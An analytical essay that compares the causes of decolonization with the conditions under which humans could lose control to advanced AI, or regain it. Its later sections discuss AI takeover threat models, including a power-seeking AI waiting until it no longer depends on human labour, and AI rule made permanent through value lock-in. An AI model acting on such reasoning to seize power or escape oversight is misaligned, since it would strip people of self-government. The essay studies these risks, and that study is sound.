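European armies sometimes lost despite having much better weapons. In *Power over Peoples*, a history of technology and Western imperialism since the fifteenth century, Headrick examines why the methods Spain used to conquer Mexico and Peru failed in Chile. One reason is that the Mapuche of southern Chile acquired horses and became skilled cavalry. They kept their independence until the 1880s. A review in the history journal Connections quotes Headrick's judgment that industrial technology was "necessary but not sufficient" for Western conquests in the nineteenth century.

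The colonizers' military advantage was largest in the late nineteenth century. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed about 10,000 men and lost around 50. About two-thirds of that army's soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese, so even this victory depended on local recruits.

Ruling powers knew that their military advantage would shrink if their opponents could buy the same weapons. In the Brussels Act of 1890, they agreed to restrict the sale of modern rifles across most of tropical Africa. Ethiopia had already imported tens of thousands, and in 1896 it destroyed an Italian army at Adwa. In northern Morocco in 1921, Abd el-Krim's forces overran a Spanish army at Annual and captured its artillery and machine guns. Spain and France needed aircraft, several hundred thousand soldiers and, in Spain's case, poison gas to defeat him by 1926.

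Weapons spread much further after 1945. The Second World War left large stocks of them around Asia, and the Soviet Union and China later supplied many independence movements. Several million colonized men had also served in the ruling powers' armies and knew how to use modern arms. The ruling powers' lead had been greatest in the air, but in 1973 rebels in Portuguese Guinea began shooting down aircraft with Soviet shoulder-fired missiles, which made it much harder for Portugal to supply and support its garrisons.

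Guerrilla methods helped movements that could not match their opponents' weapons. Guerrillas avoid large battles, live among the population and attack isolated posts and convoys. The ruling power has to protect every road, bridge and village, while the guerrillas need to be strong in only one place at a time. This raises F, the number of people needed to hold the territory, even when they control very little of it.

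The Chinese communist leader Mao Zedong turned this into a three-phase plan for winning. In the first phase, a weaker force survives and builds support in the countryside. In the second, it wears the enemy down, and in the third, it fights with a regular army. The third phase matters because guerrillas can make colonial rule expensive for decades without ending it. Trường Chinh, the head of Vietnam's Communist Party, adapted the plan in 1947 for the war against France.

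### Indochina, 1946–54

Hồ Chí Minh declared Vietnam independent in September 1945, a few weeks after Japan's surrender. France attacked in the south that month, and full-scale war began in December 1946 after negotiations failed. In its first years the war followed the early phases of Mao's model of protracted war. France held the cities and much of the two great river deltas, while Hồ's government ran scattered stretches of countryside from a base in the northern hills. Goscha calls this government an "archipelago" state in *The French Indochina War in Northern Vietnam*. No side had enough soldiers or officials to control the whole country.

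The communist victory in China in October 1949 gave Hồ a friendly neighbour to the north. From 1950 China supplied modern weapons and training, and the Vietnamese built a regular army that eventually had seven divisions. In October 1950 it defeated the French at Cao Bằng, near the Chinese border. The French commander then pulled most of his troops back to the Red River Delta around Hanoi, leaving behind artillery and large stocks of ammunition.

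The Vietnamese general Võ Nguyên Giáp concluded too soon that his army could win open battles. In January 1951 he sent waves of infantry against French positions at Vĩnh Yên, and perhaps 6,000 of his soldiers died under artillery fire and American-supplied napalm. Two more offensives in the delta failed that year. Giáp had no aircraft and few ways to shoot down French planes, so the French were still far stronger on open ground.

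Giáp then combined the two kinds of war. He broke some of his divisions into small teams, and by late 1951 about 4,000 regular soldiers were operating secretly around Hanoi, collecting rice and recruits. When the French occupied the town of Hòa Bình that November to cut his supply route, he attacked them there with his best divisions. The French beat back every assault for three months. But troops holding Hòa Bình could not protect the delta's villages, and in February 1952 the French gave up the town.

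Goscha shows how much this army depended on ordinary people. China sent weapons but no food, so the rice had to come from Vietnamese villages. Giáp used more than 300,000 porters at Hòa Bình alone. Around 1.7 million people, half of them women, carried supplies between 1950 and 1954. Hồ's government conscripted many of them, so not all were willing supporters.

The French tried to break this connection. They cleared about 100,000 people from a strip around the delta, blocked all trade across it, and bombed dams, canals and markets. Their aircraft killed tens of thousands of water buffalo, which farmers needed to plough. Food production in Hồ's territory fell steeply, but his army kept fighting.

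France had collaborators of its own. In 1949 it set up a rival Vietnamese state, whose army did much of the guarding of villages and rice. Many of the troops France sent from abroad came from Morocco, Algeria and West Africa, because French law kept conscripts from France out of the war. Goscha counts a civil war among Vietnamese as one of several simultaneous wars. He also thinks France could not have fought as it did after 1950 without American aid.

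In November 1953 the French fortified Điện Biên Phủ, a remote valley near Laos, partly to draw Giáp into another open battle. They could supply it only by air. This time his soldiers and porters hauled heavy artillery and anti-aircraft guns into the surrounding hills. The guns closed the airstrip within weeks of the first attack in March 1954, and the garrison surrendered on 7 May. France agreed in July to give up the northern half of Vietnam, and its last troops left the south in 1956.

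The Vietnamese matched French artillery at one place, Dien Bien Phu, where the French had chosen their position badly, but they never matched France in wealth, industry or air power. The garrison they captured there was a small fraction of the forces France had in Indochina. France could have sent more men, but after eight years of fighting its parliament wanted to end the war.

### Why colonial armies lost more often

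*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments and occupiers defeated about four-fifths of the insurgencies that began before the First World War and about two-fifths of the later ones. Lyall and Wilson attribute this decline mainly to mechanization. An army that moves in vehicles and brings its own fuel and food has less contact with local people, so it learns less about who the insurgents are.

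MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, attributes the change in these wars to the politics around them, not to how the armies were built and trained or to deadlier or more determined insurgents. In his account, nineteenth-century empires usually had support at home, faced no superpower that would arm their enemies, and could easily recruit local allies. They also had a wider choice of political settlements. A Victorian general could annex a kingdom, put a more compliant prince on the throne, or burn some villages and leave. By the 1950s a ruling power had to offer some path to self-government, so its opponents had reason to wait and its collaborators to worry about their future.

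MacDonald's argument seriously challenges the idea that colonized peoples won by catching up militarily. Indochina partly supports him, because Giáp's artillery came from a foreign government and France's voters had tired of the war. But the weapons mattered too, since foreign sympathy without the guns would not have closed the airstrip at Điện Biên Phủ. The two explanations are hard to separate in the data because hostile great powers were the main source of modern weapons.

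A colonial power could win a war and still give up the colony. Britain defeated the communist insurgents in Malaya, most of whom came from the Chinese minority, partly by promising independence, which it granted in 1957. In Kenya, it had crushed the Mau Mau uprising by 1956, after detaining at least 80,000 people, but it left in 1963. Both conflicts count as British victories in a list of wars but as reversals in a count of colonial outcomes.

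Fighting could also do terrible harm to the colonized, so a threat of revolt gave them leverage only if they could survive the reprisals. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald analyses 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003 and argues that ruling powers had their own strategic, normative and institutional incentives to harm civilians.

### Schools, parties and unions

Strikes, boycotts and guerrilla armies all require large numbers of people to take risks together, but each person would prefer that others risk prison. Organization turned scattered discontent into a threat, and ruling powers supplied some of the means to organize. They opened schools because they needed clerks, interpreters and teachers, and many nationalist leaders came from these occupations. Railways and ports brought together workers who could stop a colony's exports by striking.

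In the Gold Coast, Kwame Nkrumah, a former teacher, founded a mass party in 1949 and called a general strike the next year. The British jailed him. In the 1951 elections his party won 34 of the 38 seats open to popular election, most of which voters filled through electoral colleges. The governor then released him to lead the government. This fits Robinson's theory well. The governor needed a partner who could secure the population's cooperation, which the chiefs no longer could, and Nkrumah demanded independence within a few years in return.

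Independence movements needed fewer graduates and less organization when the ruling power was already losing its will to stay. The Belgian Congo had fewer than thirty university graduates in 1960, and its main parties were only a year or two old. Yet Belgium agreed to leave within about a year of serious riots in the capital in January 1959.

Lawrence argues in *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism* that people under French rule first asked mostly for equality within the empire, including the vote and the same rights as French citizens. They turned to demanding independence where France refused. Where France granted those rights, as in Martinique, Guadeloupe, French Guiana and Réunion, demands for independence stayed weak.

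India followed a similar path. The Indian National Congress, founded in 1885, spent its early decades asking for more Indians in the civil service and on the councils that advised the government. It adopted complete independence as its goal only in December 1929, after years of disappointment over reform.

Refusal gave people a motive, but they also needed an opportunity, which Lawrence finds in disruptions of colonial authority, such as a foreign invasion or the ruling power's own decision to hand over some control. *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18* (McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews of her book, reports that nine of the eleven French colonies occupied by foreign forces during the Second World War had nationalist outbreaks, while none of the twenty-one that stayed under French control did.

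That difference is very large, but it rests on fewer separate events than it seems to. The eleven occupations came from a handful of campaigns, including Japan's takeover of Indochina and the Allied landings in North Africa, and neighbouring colonies could copy one another.

Lawrence's monthly data on Morocco from 1934 to 1956 allow comparisons within one colony over time. Nationalist protest was more common when French authority was disrupted, and a larger share of it took the form of mass demonstrations. In calmer periods activists often used religious and other holidays as cover for gatherings that the police would otherwise have stopped.

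The two reviewers, MacDonald and Harris Mylonas, raise good objections. MacDonald points out that India stayed firmly under British control throughout the war but had huge nationalist protests straight afterwards. Japan occupied Malaya, but Britain quickly restored its authority there and weakened nationalist demands with timely concessions. He also doubts whether a few small territories with a long history of French rule can show that equality would have worked elsewhere. Mylonas thinks that some people who asked for equality may already have been nationalists.

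Lawrence's evidence about the effects of equality also depends on its end date, as New Caledonia shows. The reviews list it among the places where France granted political rights and calls for independence were muted. That was true in the 1950s, but by the 1980s many Kanaks were fighting for independence. They had gained the vote as individuals while immigration was making them a minority, so even with equal rights they could not win a referendum on their own.

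She is more persuasive when she argues that people could foresee little of this. In November 1942, French administrators reported that "the attachment Moroccans have to France is deeper and more sincere than ever". Allied troops landed in Morocco that month. The Independence Party formed in January 1944, and Morocco became independent twelve years later.

Repression did not reliably stop resistance to colonial rule. After a nationalist demonstration at Sétif in Algeria turned violent in May 1945, Algerians killed 103 Europeans. French troops and settlers then killed many more Algerians. The true figure is unknown, but the historian Alistair Horne wrote in 1977 that most French historians accepted about 6,000 (cited in Lawrence 2010). Algeria was fairly quiet for the next nine years. But Lawrence argues in *Triggering Nationalist Violence* (2010) that imprisoning leading nationalists could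 make things worse for the ruling power later, because new groups used violence as they competed to replace them.

### Survival as a majority

All of this leverage depended on a large surviving population. Gandhi's campaigns needed millions of participants, Giáp's army needed porters and rice, and Nkrumah's party needed a majority of the votes. In most of Asia and Africa, the colonized greatly outnumbered the newcomers throughout the colonial period. The table gives the European share of the population in six places and the year colonial or settler rule ended.

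| Place | European share of the population | Rule ended |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1901 | Under 0.1% | 1947 |
| Kenya, 1962 | Under 1% | 1963 |
| Rhodesia, 1969 | About 5% | 1980 |
| Algeria, 1954 | About 10% | 1962 |
| South Africa, 1951 | About 21% | 1994 |
| Australia, 1901 | About 97% | Not ended |

In these cases, settlers generally held power longer where they were more numerous, and their rule has lasted to the present where they made up nearly the whole population. Algeria is an exception, and these are well-known cases, not a random sample.

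Disease accounts for much of the contrast. Asia and much of Africa had shared smallpox, measles and other infections with Europe for centuries, so European contact did not depopulate them as it did large parts of the Americas and Australia. Malaria and yellow fever also kept Europeans from settling in most of tropical Africa.

Colonized peoples also had leverage when their rulers depended on them for taxes, cotton, rubber or recruits. Officials in German South West Africa pointed to this dependence during the 1904 war against the Herero. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed destroying the Herero, largely because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and labourers. He lost his command to a general who ordered their extermination. Berlin withdrew the order after about two months, but most of the killing had already happened, so the protection the Herero gained from being useful came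 too late for most of them.

Settlers in South Africa took most of the land from Africans, but their mines, farms and factories could not run without African workers. Black trade unions grew quickly after a wave of strikes in Durban in 1973. The government legalized them in 1979, and in the 1980s they became one of the strongest forces against apartheid, the system of white minority rule. Mining companies defeated a strike in 1987 by dismissing about 50,000 strikers, but they still had to hire black miners afterwards.

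Even where colonized people were a large majority, their leverage depended on limits to what the ruling power would do. General Lionel-Max Chassin, who had commanded the French air force in Indochina, regretted in 1956 that France had not destroyed more food. If it had killed all the buffalo and destroyed all the rice, he claimed, "we would have had the Vietnamese at our mercy".

The original inhabitants had little to withhold where settlers wanted the land and could work it themselves. Robinson described white settlers as ready-made collaborators because they supplied the taxes, soldiers, clerks and export crops that ruling powers elsewhere had to get from local people. A strike by Aboriginal Australians could hurt the northern cattle stations, which depended on their labour, but not the government in Melbourne or the farms and cities of the south.

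## Whether the causes of decolonization could operate against advanced AI

Settlers in Australia could farm, police and govern the country without Aboriginal help, whereas British officials in India depended on Indians for almost everything. An AI system that ran its own factories and police would be more like the settlers. But colonial rule ended for several reasons besides the rulers' dependence on the people they ruled, and some of those reasons might still apply to AI.

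Some causes of decolonization might make AI rule milder without ending it. Theodor Leutwein opposed destroying the Herero because the colony needed their labour, but he had no plan to free them.

| Cause | How it worked against colonial rule | What it would require with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's need for the ruled | Strikes, boycotts and refusals made governing expensive | AI systems that still depend on human work, taxes or consent |
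| Catching up in technology | Rebels obtained modern weapons | People with AI of their own that is about as capable |
| Rivalry among the strong | Other powers armed rebels or pressed rulers to leave | Several AI powers, at least one of which gains from human independence |
| Moral concern on the ruling side | Ruling other peoples became hard to defend | AI systems that care whether people govern themselves as well as how they live |
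| The cost of holding on | Rule cost more than it brought in | Control that stays expensive for AI |
| Turnover among rulers | New leaders gave up colonies their predecessors had fought for | Successors, or changes of goals, that favour letting go |
| Survival of the ruled | Colonized majorities outlasted their rulers | A human population still able to govern itself |

### The ruler's need for the ruled

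*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, builds its argument on the observation that most governments treat their people tolerably in part because they need them. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence both without trying, because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

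The argument draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. "Rentier states", which live on oil or other outside income instead of taxes, depend less on their citizens, so their governments can ignore most of them and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. AI could likewise provide a government with income that doesn't depend on its citizens, and could also replace them in the army and the civil service.

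The loss could be irreversible because people would also lose the means of undoing it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payment prevents poverty, but citizens depend on the government more than it depends on them, so they have little leverage if it later cuts the payment. Companies that have replaced their workers can spend the profits lobbying for rules that let them replace more. A country that keeps people in charge of its army or economy may fall behind one that does not. Young people stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. The loss could happen "even if every AI does exactly what it's told", according to the introduction to Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors.

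Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, has proposed a test of how much AI still needs people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she imagines that a plague one day kills everyone. A self-sufficient population of AI systems could then repair itself, keep its power plants running and mine the materials it needed to expand.

AI systems in 2026 would fail this test because they still depend on people for their hardware. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, which rely on thousands of engineers and on suppliers in many countries. People also build and repair the power lines, cooling systems and mines. For work done entirely on a computer, the dependence on people is disappearing fast. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) noted that OpenAI's staff were giving its coding tool Codex "repetitive, well-scoped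 tasks" in 2025. A year later, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that AI will pass her test within five to ten years. In an interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, she says she expects systems in the early 2030s to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task. These systems could first use human labour to build robots, then perhaps take over chipmaking, repairs and the gathering of raw materials within another one or two years. Those who expect slower change reply that people always predict revolutions and are always wrong.

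People therefore have a great deal of leverage over AI today, at least if they could organize to use it. But while colonial rulers needed their subjects for as long as they ruled, an AI system that sought power and understood its dependence on people would have a reason to wait until it no longer needed them. If AI took over too early, technicians and miners might be able to do to it what Indian soldiers and clerks did to Britain, because modern supply chains are fragile. Otherwise, human labour gives people a good chance of preventing AI rule but a poor chance of ending it once it had begun.

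### A ruler's stake in human output

Thompson, an economist, is more hopeful. He assumes a superintelligence that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare, and asks when it would still hold back from taking everything.

| Humanity's position | What restrains the AI | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish it | The threat of sanctions | Trades |
| It is too strong to punish but has rivals | People can move to a rival | Takes some of what people produce |
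| It has no rivals | People would produce less in future | Taxes people and leaves them enough to keep working |
| It has no lasting stake in people | People refuse to produce a surplus | Pays in advance, or ignores them |

The third case is closest to colonial rule. Suppose that seizing everything gives the AI 100 units this year and 10 in each later year, because people no longer bother to produce much. Taxing them gives it 40 every year. Let d be the value today of one unit of next year's income. Thompson's condition for taxing to be the better choice is then

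d ≥ (100 − 40) / (100 − 10) ≈ 0.67

He expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily. It has no natural lifespan, so it should care about the distant future and have a d close to 1. It would then govern as a "rational autocrat", and might even commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to produce more.

This model leaves out that the AI could use the land, energy and materials itself after seizing everything. If it earned 50 a year that way instead of 10, the condition would become d ≥ 60/50, or 1.2, which is impossible because d is less than 1. Even a patient AI would not be deterred from seizing everything once it could earn at least as much from people's resources without them as it could by taxing them.

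Thompson answers part of this objection with the idea of comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at everything, its computing power may be so valuable for other work that it leaves simple tasks to them. But people also use farmland, water and electricity, so the AI would have to weigh what they produce against what it could do with those resources itself. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could outbid people for such resources. Human labour could still have some value, but people might earn too little from it to buy the food they need.

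In the fourth case in the table, people produce only what they need until the AI pays in advance, because it cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet. This resembles Gandhi's non-cooperation. The strategy works only if the AI wants their goods enough to wait for them. Otherwise it leaves them alone at subsistence level, which is the closest outcome to independence in the model.

Thompson gives good reasons to expect restraint from an AI that still profits from human work, but no reasons to expect it to give up power. A ruler that earns a steady income from its subjects has a motive both to keep them healthy and to keep ruling them. Thompson accepts this when he discusses slavery, where he expects a patient AI to give the humans it owns food, healthcare and education if that raised their output.

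### Catching up in technology

A modern rifle made a Moroccan fighter about as dangerous as a Spanish one, but no weapon will make a person think as fast as a computer. People would have to catch up by using AI of their own. Acquiring it should in some ways be easier than smuggling guns, since a trained AI system is a set of files that someone can copy in hours, although running it takes a lot of hardware.

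The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a hopeful argument of this kind, which van der Merwe and Stafforini summarized in a newsletter in early 2023. Barak and Edelman expected the contest to be between AI systems with long-term goals and people aided by AI systems with short-term goals. They thought AI's advantage over people would be much smaller in long-term planning than in short tasks, so people with good AI tools might be able to compete.

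Their argument concerns whether people would lose control in the first place. People who had already lost it would have to obtain advanced AI while their ruler tried to stop them. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first released in 2022, that ruler would have to watch people closely enough to keep them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or settling uninhabited parts of space. Governments struggled to keep rifles out of Africa because so many merchants would sell them, but advanced chips would be easier to control because few factories can make them.

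People have a much better chance of keeping up with AI than of catching up after they have lost. Even the Vietnamese general Võ Nguyên Giáp relied on China for his heavy guns, so catching up may depend on rivalry between powerful states.

### Rivalry among the strong

Several AI powers might compete, as the great powers did. The AI commentator Holden Karnofsky has suggested using AI systems to check one another, and Thompson's second case shows how competition could help people even if no AI cares about them. If some people can move to a rival and bring their productive capacity with them, each AI has a reason to take less. AI systems that are not yet self-sufficient might also need human allies who control factories, power stations or armies.

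Colonial history gives mixed support to the hope that rivalry among AIs would help humans gain independence. The Tlaxcalans allied with Cortés and won privileges, but not sovereignty. Rivalry between empires usually just gave a colony a new ruler, as when Germany lost its African territories after the First World War. After 1945, rivalry favored independence because the United States and the Soviet Union could both gain friends, trading partners and UN votes among the new states. A rival AI would support human independence for similar reasons only if independent people had something to offer it.

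AI powers might also find it easier to make peace than empires did. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties with different values could jointly design an AI system to represent their compromise, then give the system the power to enforce it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, extends this to treaties between countries. If each side could inspect the other's military AI and confirm that it would obey the treaty, the agreement could last indefinitely. Britain and France never had such a guarantee from each other or from the superpowers.

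In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that even a power that dominated the Earth would eventually face alien civilizations, in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise permanent order. This is a fair objection to the claim that such an order could last forever, but aliens would arrive too late to help anyone living in the first billion years, and they might have no interest in restoring human government.

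Rivalry between AI systems is more likely to work than people catching up with them, especially in the early years, when the rivals might still need people. After that, competition is more likely to give people a milder ruler, or a choice of rulers, than self-government.

### Moral concern among the rulers

AI systems learn from human writing, and their developers train them to treat people well. Some concern for people could therefore survive in systems that otherwise pursue their own goals. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues in detail that this concern would keep humanity alive and comfortable but not in power.

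1. A fully developed superintelligence would have no practical use for people. It would therefore have no reason to exploit them, unlike a conqueror or a factory farmer.
2. Keeping humanity alive and comfortable would take only a tiny share of the resources available to it.
3. Even slight concern for people might be enough to make it pay that price. People would probably save a civilization of intelligent octopuses if doing so were cheap and completely safe.
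4. If AI systems can keep their own values from drifting, that slight concern will last.

In this scenario, people live well on a tiny share of resources, while AI systems take nearly everything else in about 4 billion reachable galaxies. The arrangement is permanent because AI systems would have to give up matter and energy to give people more, and both remain scarce even for a superintelligence.

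Commenters questioned the third step. One called the balance very fragile because slightly less concern would lead to extinction and slightly more would lead to real power-sharing. Another cited indigenous peoples and extinct species as evidence that caring a little is often not enough. Supporters replied that people spend some of their wealth on endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI civilization's resources would easily preserve humanity.

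The supporters have the stronger argument if AI systems care about people, but AI systems would still rule, though mildly. Slight concern gives an AI a reason to feed people, but not necessarily a reason to let them govern. Resolution 1514 went much further, because it treated self-government as a right even for peoples whom the ruling powers considered unprepared. An AI that believed it could run human affairs better than people could would need to accept that principle to let people govern themselves, and treating them well would not by itself show that it had.

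The fourth step also makes a later change of heart less likely. Europeans took centuries to turn against colonial rule, as new generations and new arguments replaced old ones. A ruler whose values never drift would become neither crueller nor more generous. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns of a related risk, that systems built around the values of 2026 could be working against what people want by 2050.

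One promising exception is an institution that resists all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Finnveden and colleagues note that such an institution is possible. An AI government built this way would return power to people if they voted for that. Moral concern could probably end AI rule only if people built in such an exit before they lost control of the system.

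### The cost of holding on

Rule pays when R − T > wF/m, and AI could greatly reduce the right side, the cost of holding a territory. Copies of a program would replace soldiers and officials, so w, the cost of each, would be little more than the price of hardware and electricity. Nobody at home would mourn the copies or vote against sending more. The military advantage, m, could also be enormous.

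In the last row of the earlier example, governing the colony brought in only 30 more than trading with it, while holding it cost 75. If AI cut w from 1.5 to 0.15 and raised m from 4 to 40, holding the colony would cost 0.75. Governing would then be more profitable than trading again, even though it still brought in only 30 more.

An AI might still leave if it gained nothing by staying. The LessWrong argument implies that people would eventually have little that a superintelligence wanted, and the AI might put its effort into space instead. Rich countries gave up small islands that cost them very little. But Britain had no reason to fear an independent Tuvalu. People who had built one superintelligence might build another that would compete with the first, so an AI ruler would have a security reason to keep watching them even after it had lost interest in their work and land.

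Of the causes of decolonization, the financial and human toll of keeping colonies is the least likely to operate against advanced AI. That toll helped end colonial rule because it fell on taxpayers and conscripts, and an AI ruler could rule without either.

### Turnover and the mechanics of lock-in

Governments change because leaders die, lose elections, fall in coups or change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought down states or changed their values in the past, and explain how advanced AI could remove each one. Foreign enemies would not matter if one power, or a stable alliance, dominated the world. AI systems do not age, so nobody has to succeed them. New inventions would stop disrupting society once society had discovered nearly everything. Rebels inside the state would have no soldiers to win over if the army consisted of AI systems that shared the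 ruler's goals.

They then show how an institution could keep the same goals for millions of years. It would first need to store them. A written constitution leaves many questions open, but a stored AI system could answer new ones as its designers intended. Digital files can also last almost without error if the institution keeps several copies and uses the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five, and 1 in 80 million with nine. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far enough apart that a single earthquake or meteor could not damage them all.

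Storing a goal perfectly does not guarantee that the AI will keep acting on it. An AI has to learn about a changing world, and learning may shift its values, as it does with people. Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies:

- The institution can restart the original, unchanged system and ask it to judge hard cases.
- It can give several copies the same facts in a different order and see whether they agree.
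- Systems that have learned little can supervise those that have learned more.
- The institution can ban any line of thought that keeps causing trouble, and even stop philosophy or new technology altogether.

MacAskill compares the first of these to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and about suppressing rivals solid, and are somewhat less sure of the argument about preventing drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, though they do not predict that anyone will build one.

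Their report also assumes that people have solved alignment, meaning that they can build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they choose. It does not examine how stable the world would be after AI systems had seized power against their makers' wishes. Such systems would have an alignment problem of their own, since they would need successors, or improved versions of themselves, that still shared their goals. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) suggests this could be hard, because an AI that rewrites itself may also rewrite its goals. The paper expresses doubt that the simpler safeguards, such as having one AI guard another's goals, would work for systems at the human level or beyond. A cautious AI could refuse to improve itself, but that would leave it weaker against any rival that took the risk.

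Even if an AI's goals drifted, people would not necessarily get their sovereignty back. The officers who took power in Lisbon in 1974 wanted to end Portugal's colonial wars, so the change of government led directly to independence for the colonies. A random change in an AI's goals could just as well make it harsher, and few of the goals it might drift to would include handing power to people.

Finnveden and colleagues also use the idea of a hazard, but in the opposite direction. If a society has some fixed chance each year of settling into a permanent state, it will eventually do so. Both hazards could operate under AI rule. If a is the yearly chance that the rule ends and b is the yearly chance that it becomes permanent, the chance that it ends first is

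a / (a + b)

Suppose that each year people have a 1 percent chance of regaining control and AI rule has a 0.5 percent chance of becoming permanent. People would then regain control two times in three. If the chance of permanent rule were 2 percent, they would regain control only one time in three. A long wait therefore helps people only if AI rule stays open to change throughout it.

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, explains how a and b could get worse over time, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A ruler who is secure for ten years can use that time to become secure for fifty, and then use those fifty years to become secure for much longer. Colonial rulers also felt secure in 1939, but they could not use that security to make their soldiers permanently loyal or their successors think like them.

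The stronger case is that AI rulers would rarely change, or would change in ways that didn't free anyone. It is less certain than the case about costs, because nobody has yet built a system that learns for decades without its goals changing.

### Survival of the ruled

People could regain control from AI systems only if some people survived. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, humanity is unlikely to survive for long once AI systems control the future and most of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt is more optimistic, estimating that people would survive about three-quarters of takeovers, and the LessWrong argument is also more optimistic. The disagreement is mainly about whether AI systems would care about people at all, which nobody can currently settle.

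People who survived the arrival of advanced AI might be less able to govern themselves, or less likely to want freedom, than colonized majorities were. One supporter of the LessWrong argument concedes that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone now living die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and old internet archives. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects that a future dictator could design new beings, and perhaps choose the preferences of people's children, so that the whole population sincerely supported the regime.

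Kulveit and colleagues offer a less extreme comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America. In some ways their cultures are more vibrant than ever, because modern tools help artists to work and communities to keep in touch. Yet these peoples have little influence over the states they live in. Human culture could similarly flourish under AI while humans had little influence. Surviving in this way would keep a later recovery possible but would not by itself cause one.

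### Barnett and a peaceful loss of power

Some people would not see the end of human dominance as a loss that needs reversing. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which AI systems lawfully gain most of the world's wealth and influence while people keep their rights and grow richer. He rules out any future in which AI systems steal people's property or take away all their legal rights.

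Barnett's historical model is the European aristocracy. Landowners dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution and lost that position within a century or two. Many aristocrats still did well, because the new wealth did not come at their expense and some of them invested in it. Barnett also makes a moral argument. We let children grow up and take over the world from us, so he sees no good reason to deny the same to AI systems with minds as rich as ours merely because they run on silicon. He accepts that there are practical reasons to grant AI systems legal freedoms slowly, and he thinks those freedoms would give them less reason to rebel.

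Barnett's argument usefully corrects the assumption that losing relative power is always a disaster. On the scale used earlier for colonized peoples, his peaceful future would score as "absorbed", like the Asante in Ghana. But the Asante are still a large part of Ghana's population, while humans might become such a small part of an AI civilization that they would be closer to the position of Indigenous Australians, who can vote but are easily outvoted.

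The aristocrats' fate also depended on who held power next. British landowners mostly kept their property as their influence declined, while French nobles in the 1790s and Russian nobles after 1917 often lost their land and sometimes their lives. The laws that protected British landowners lasted because the new ruling groups chose to keep them. People who had peacefully given up most of their power to AI systems would depend on those systems to make the same choice for as long as both existed.

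### A few people ruling through AI

AI might also remain obedient and give a small group of people control over everyone else. Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* consider this the more likely danger. They argue that if AI systems do broadly what their owners ask, the owners should be able to notice that they are losing control and use AI to prevent it. Most people could still lose their influence to those owners.

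The population would lose about as much leverage under human rulers who used advanced AI as under AI rulers. These human rulers would not need people as soldiers, clerks or taxpayers, and AI would make rebellion easy to detect and cheap to suppress. Strikes and boycotts would therefore work no better than against AI rulers.

The rulers themselves could still quarrel, and the losing side might look for allies among the public, as political factions often have. They could feel shame, or have children who disagreed with them. They would also age. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also report the researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Coups, revolts and defeats evidently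 remove most dictators before old age does. AI could protect a ruler from those as well, so ending ageing might keep dictators in power for much longer than Sandberg estimates.

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. A group of rulers could get a similar result without copying anyone, by writing a constitution and having AI systems enforce it. They would not need to agree on everything at the start, because they could secure their position for a few decades and decide later what to make permanent.

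A group that takes power might not keep it permanently. The technologies that would let it do so may arrive years later, and until then its rulers would still be mortal and divided. The rulers might also not want permanent power. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may choose to build an institution that pursues a goal its founders could not later change.

Rule by a few people is therefore more likely to end than rule by AI systems with goals of their own, and it is most likely to end in its first generation. The public might not gain from this, since one small group could replace another. The nearest colonial precedent is Portugal's dictatorship, which fell when its own army officers turned against it, but a dictator with an AI army would have no such officers.
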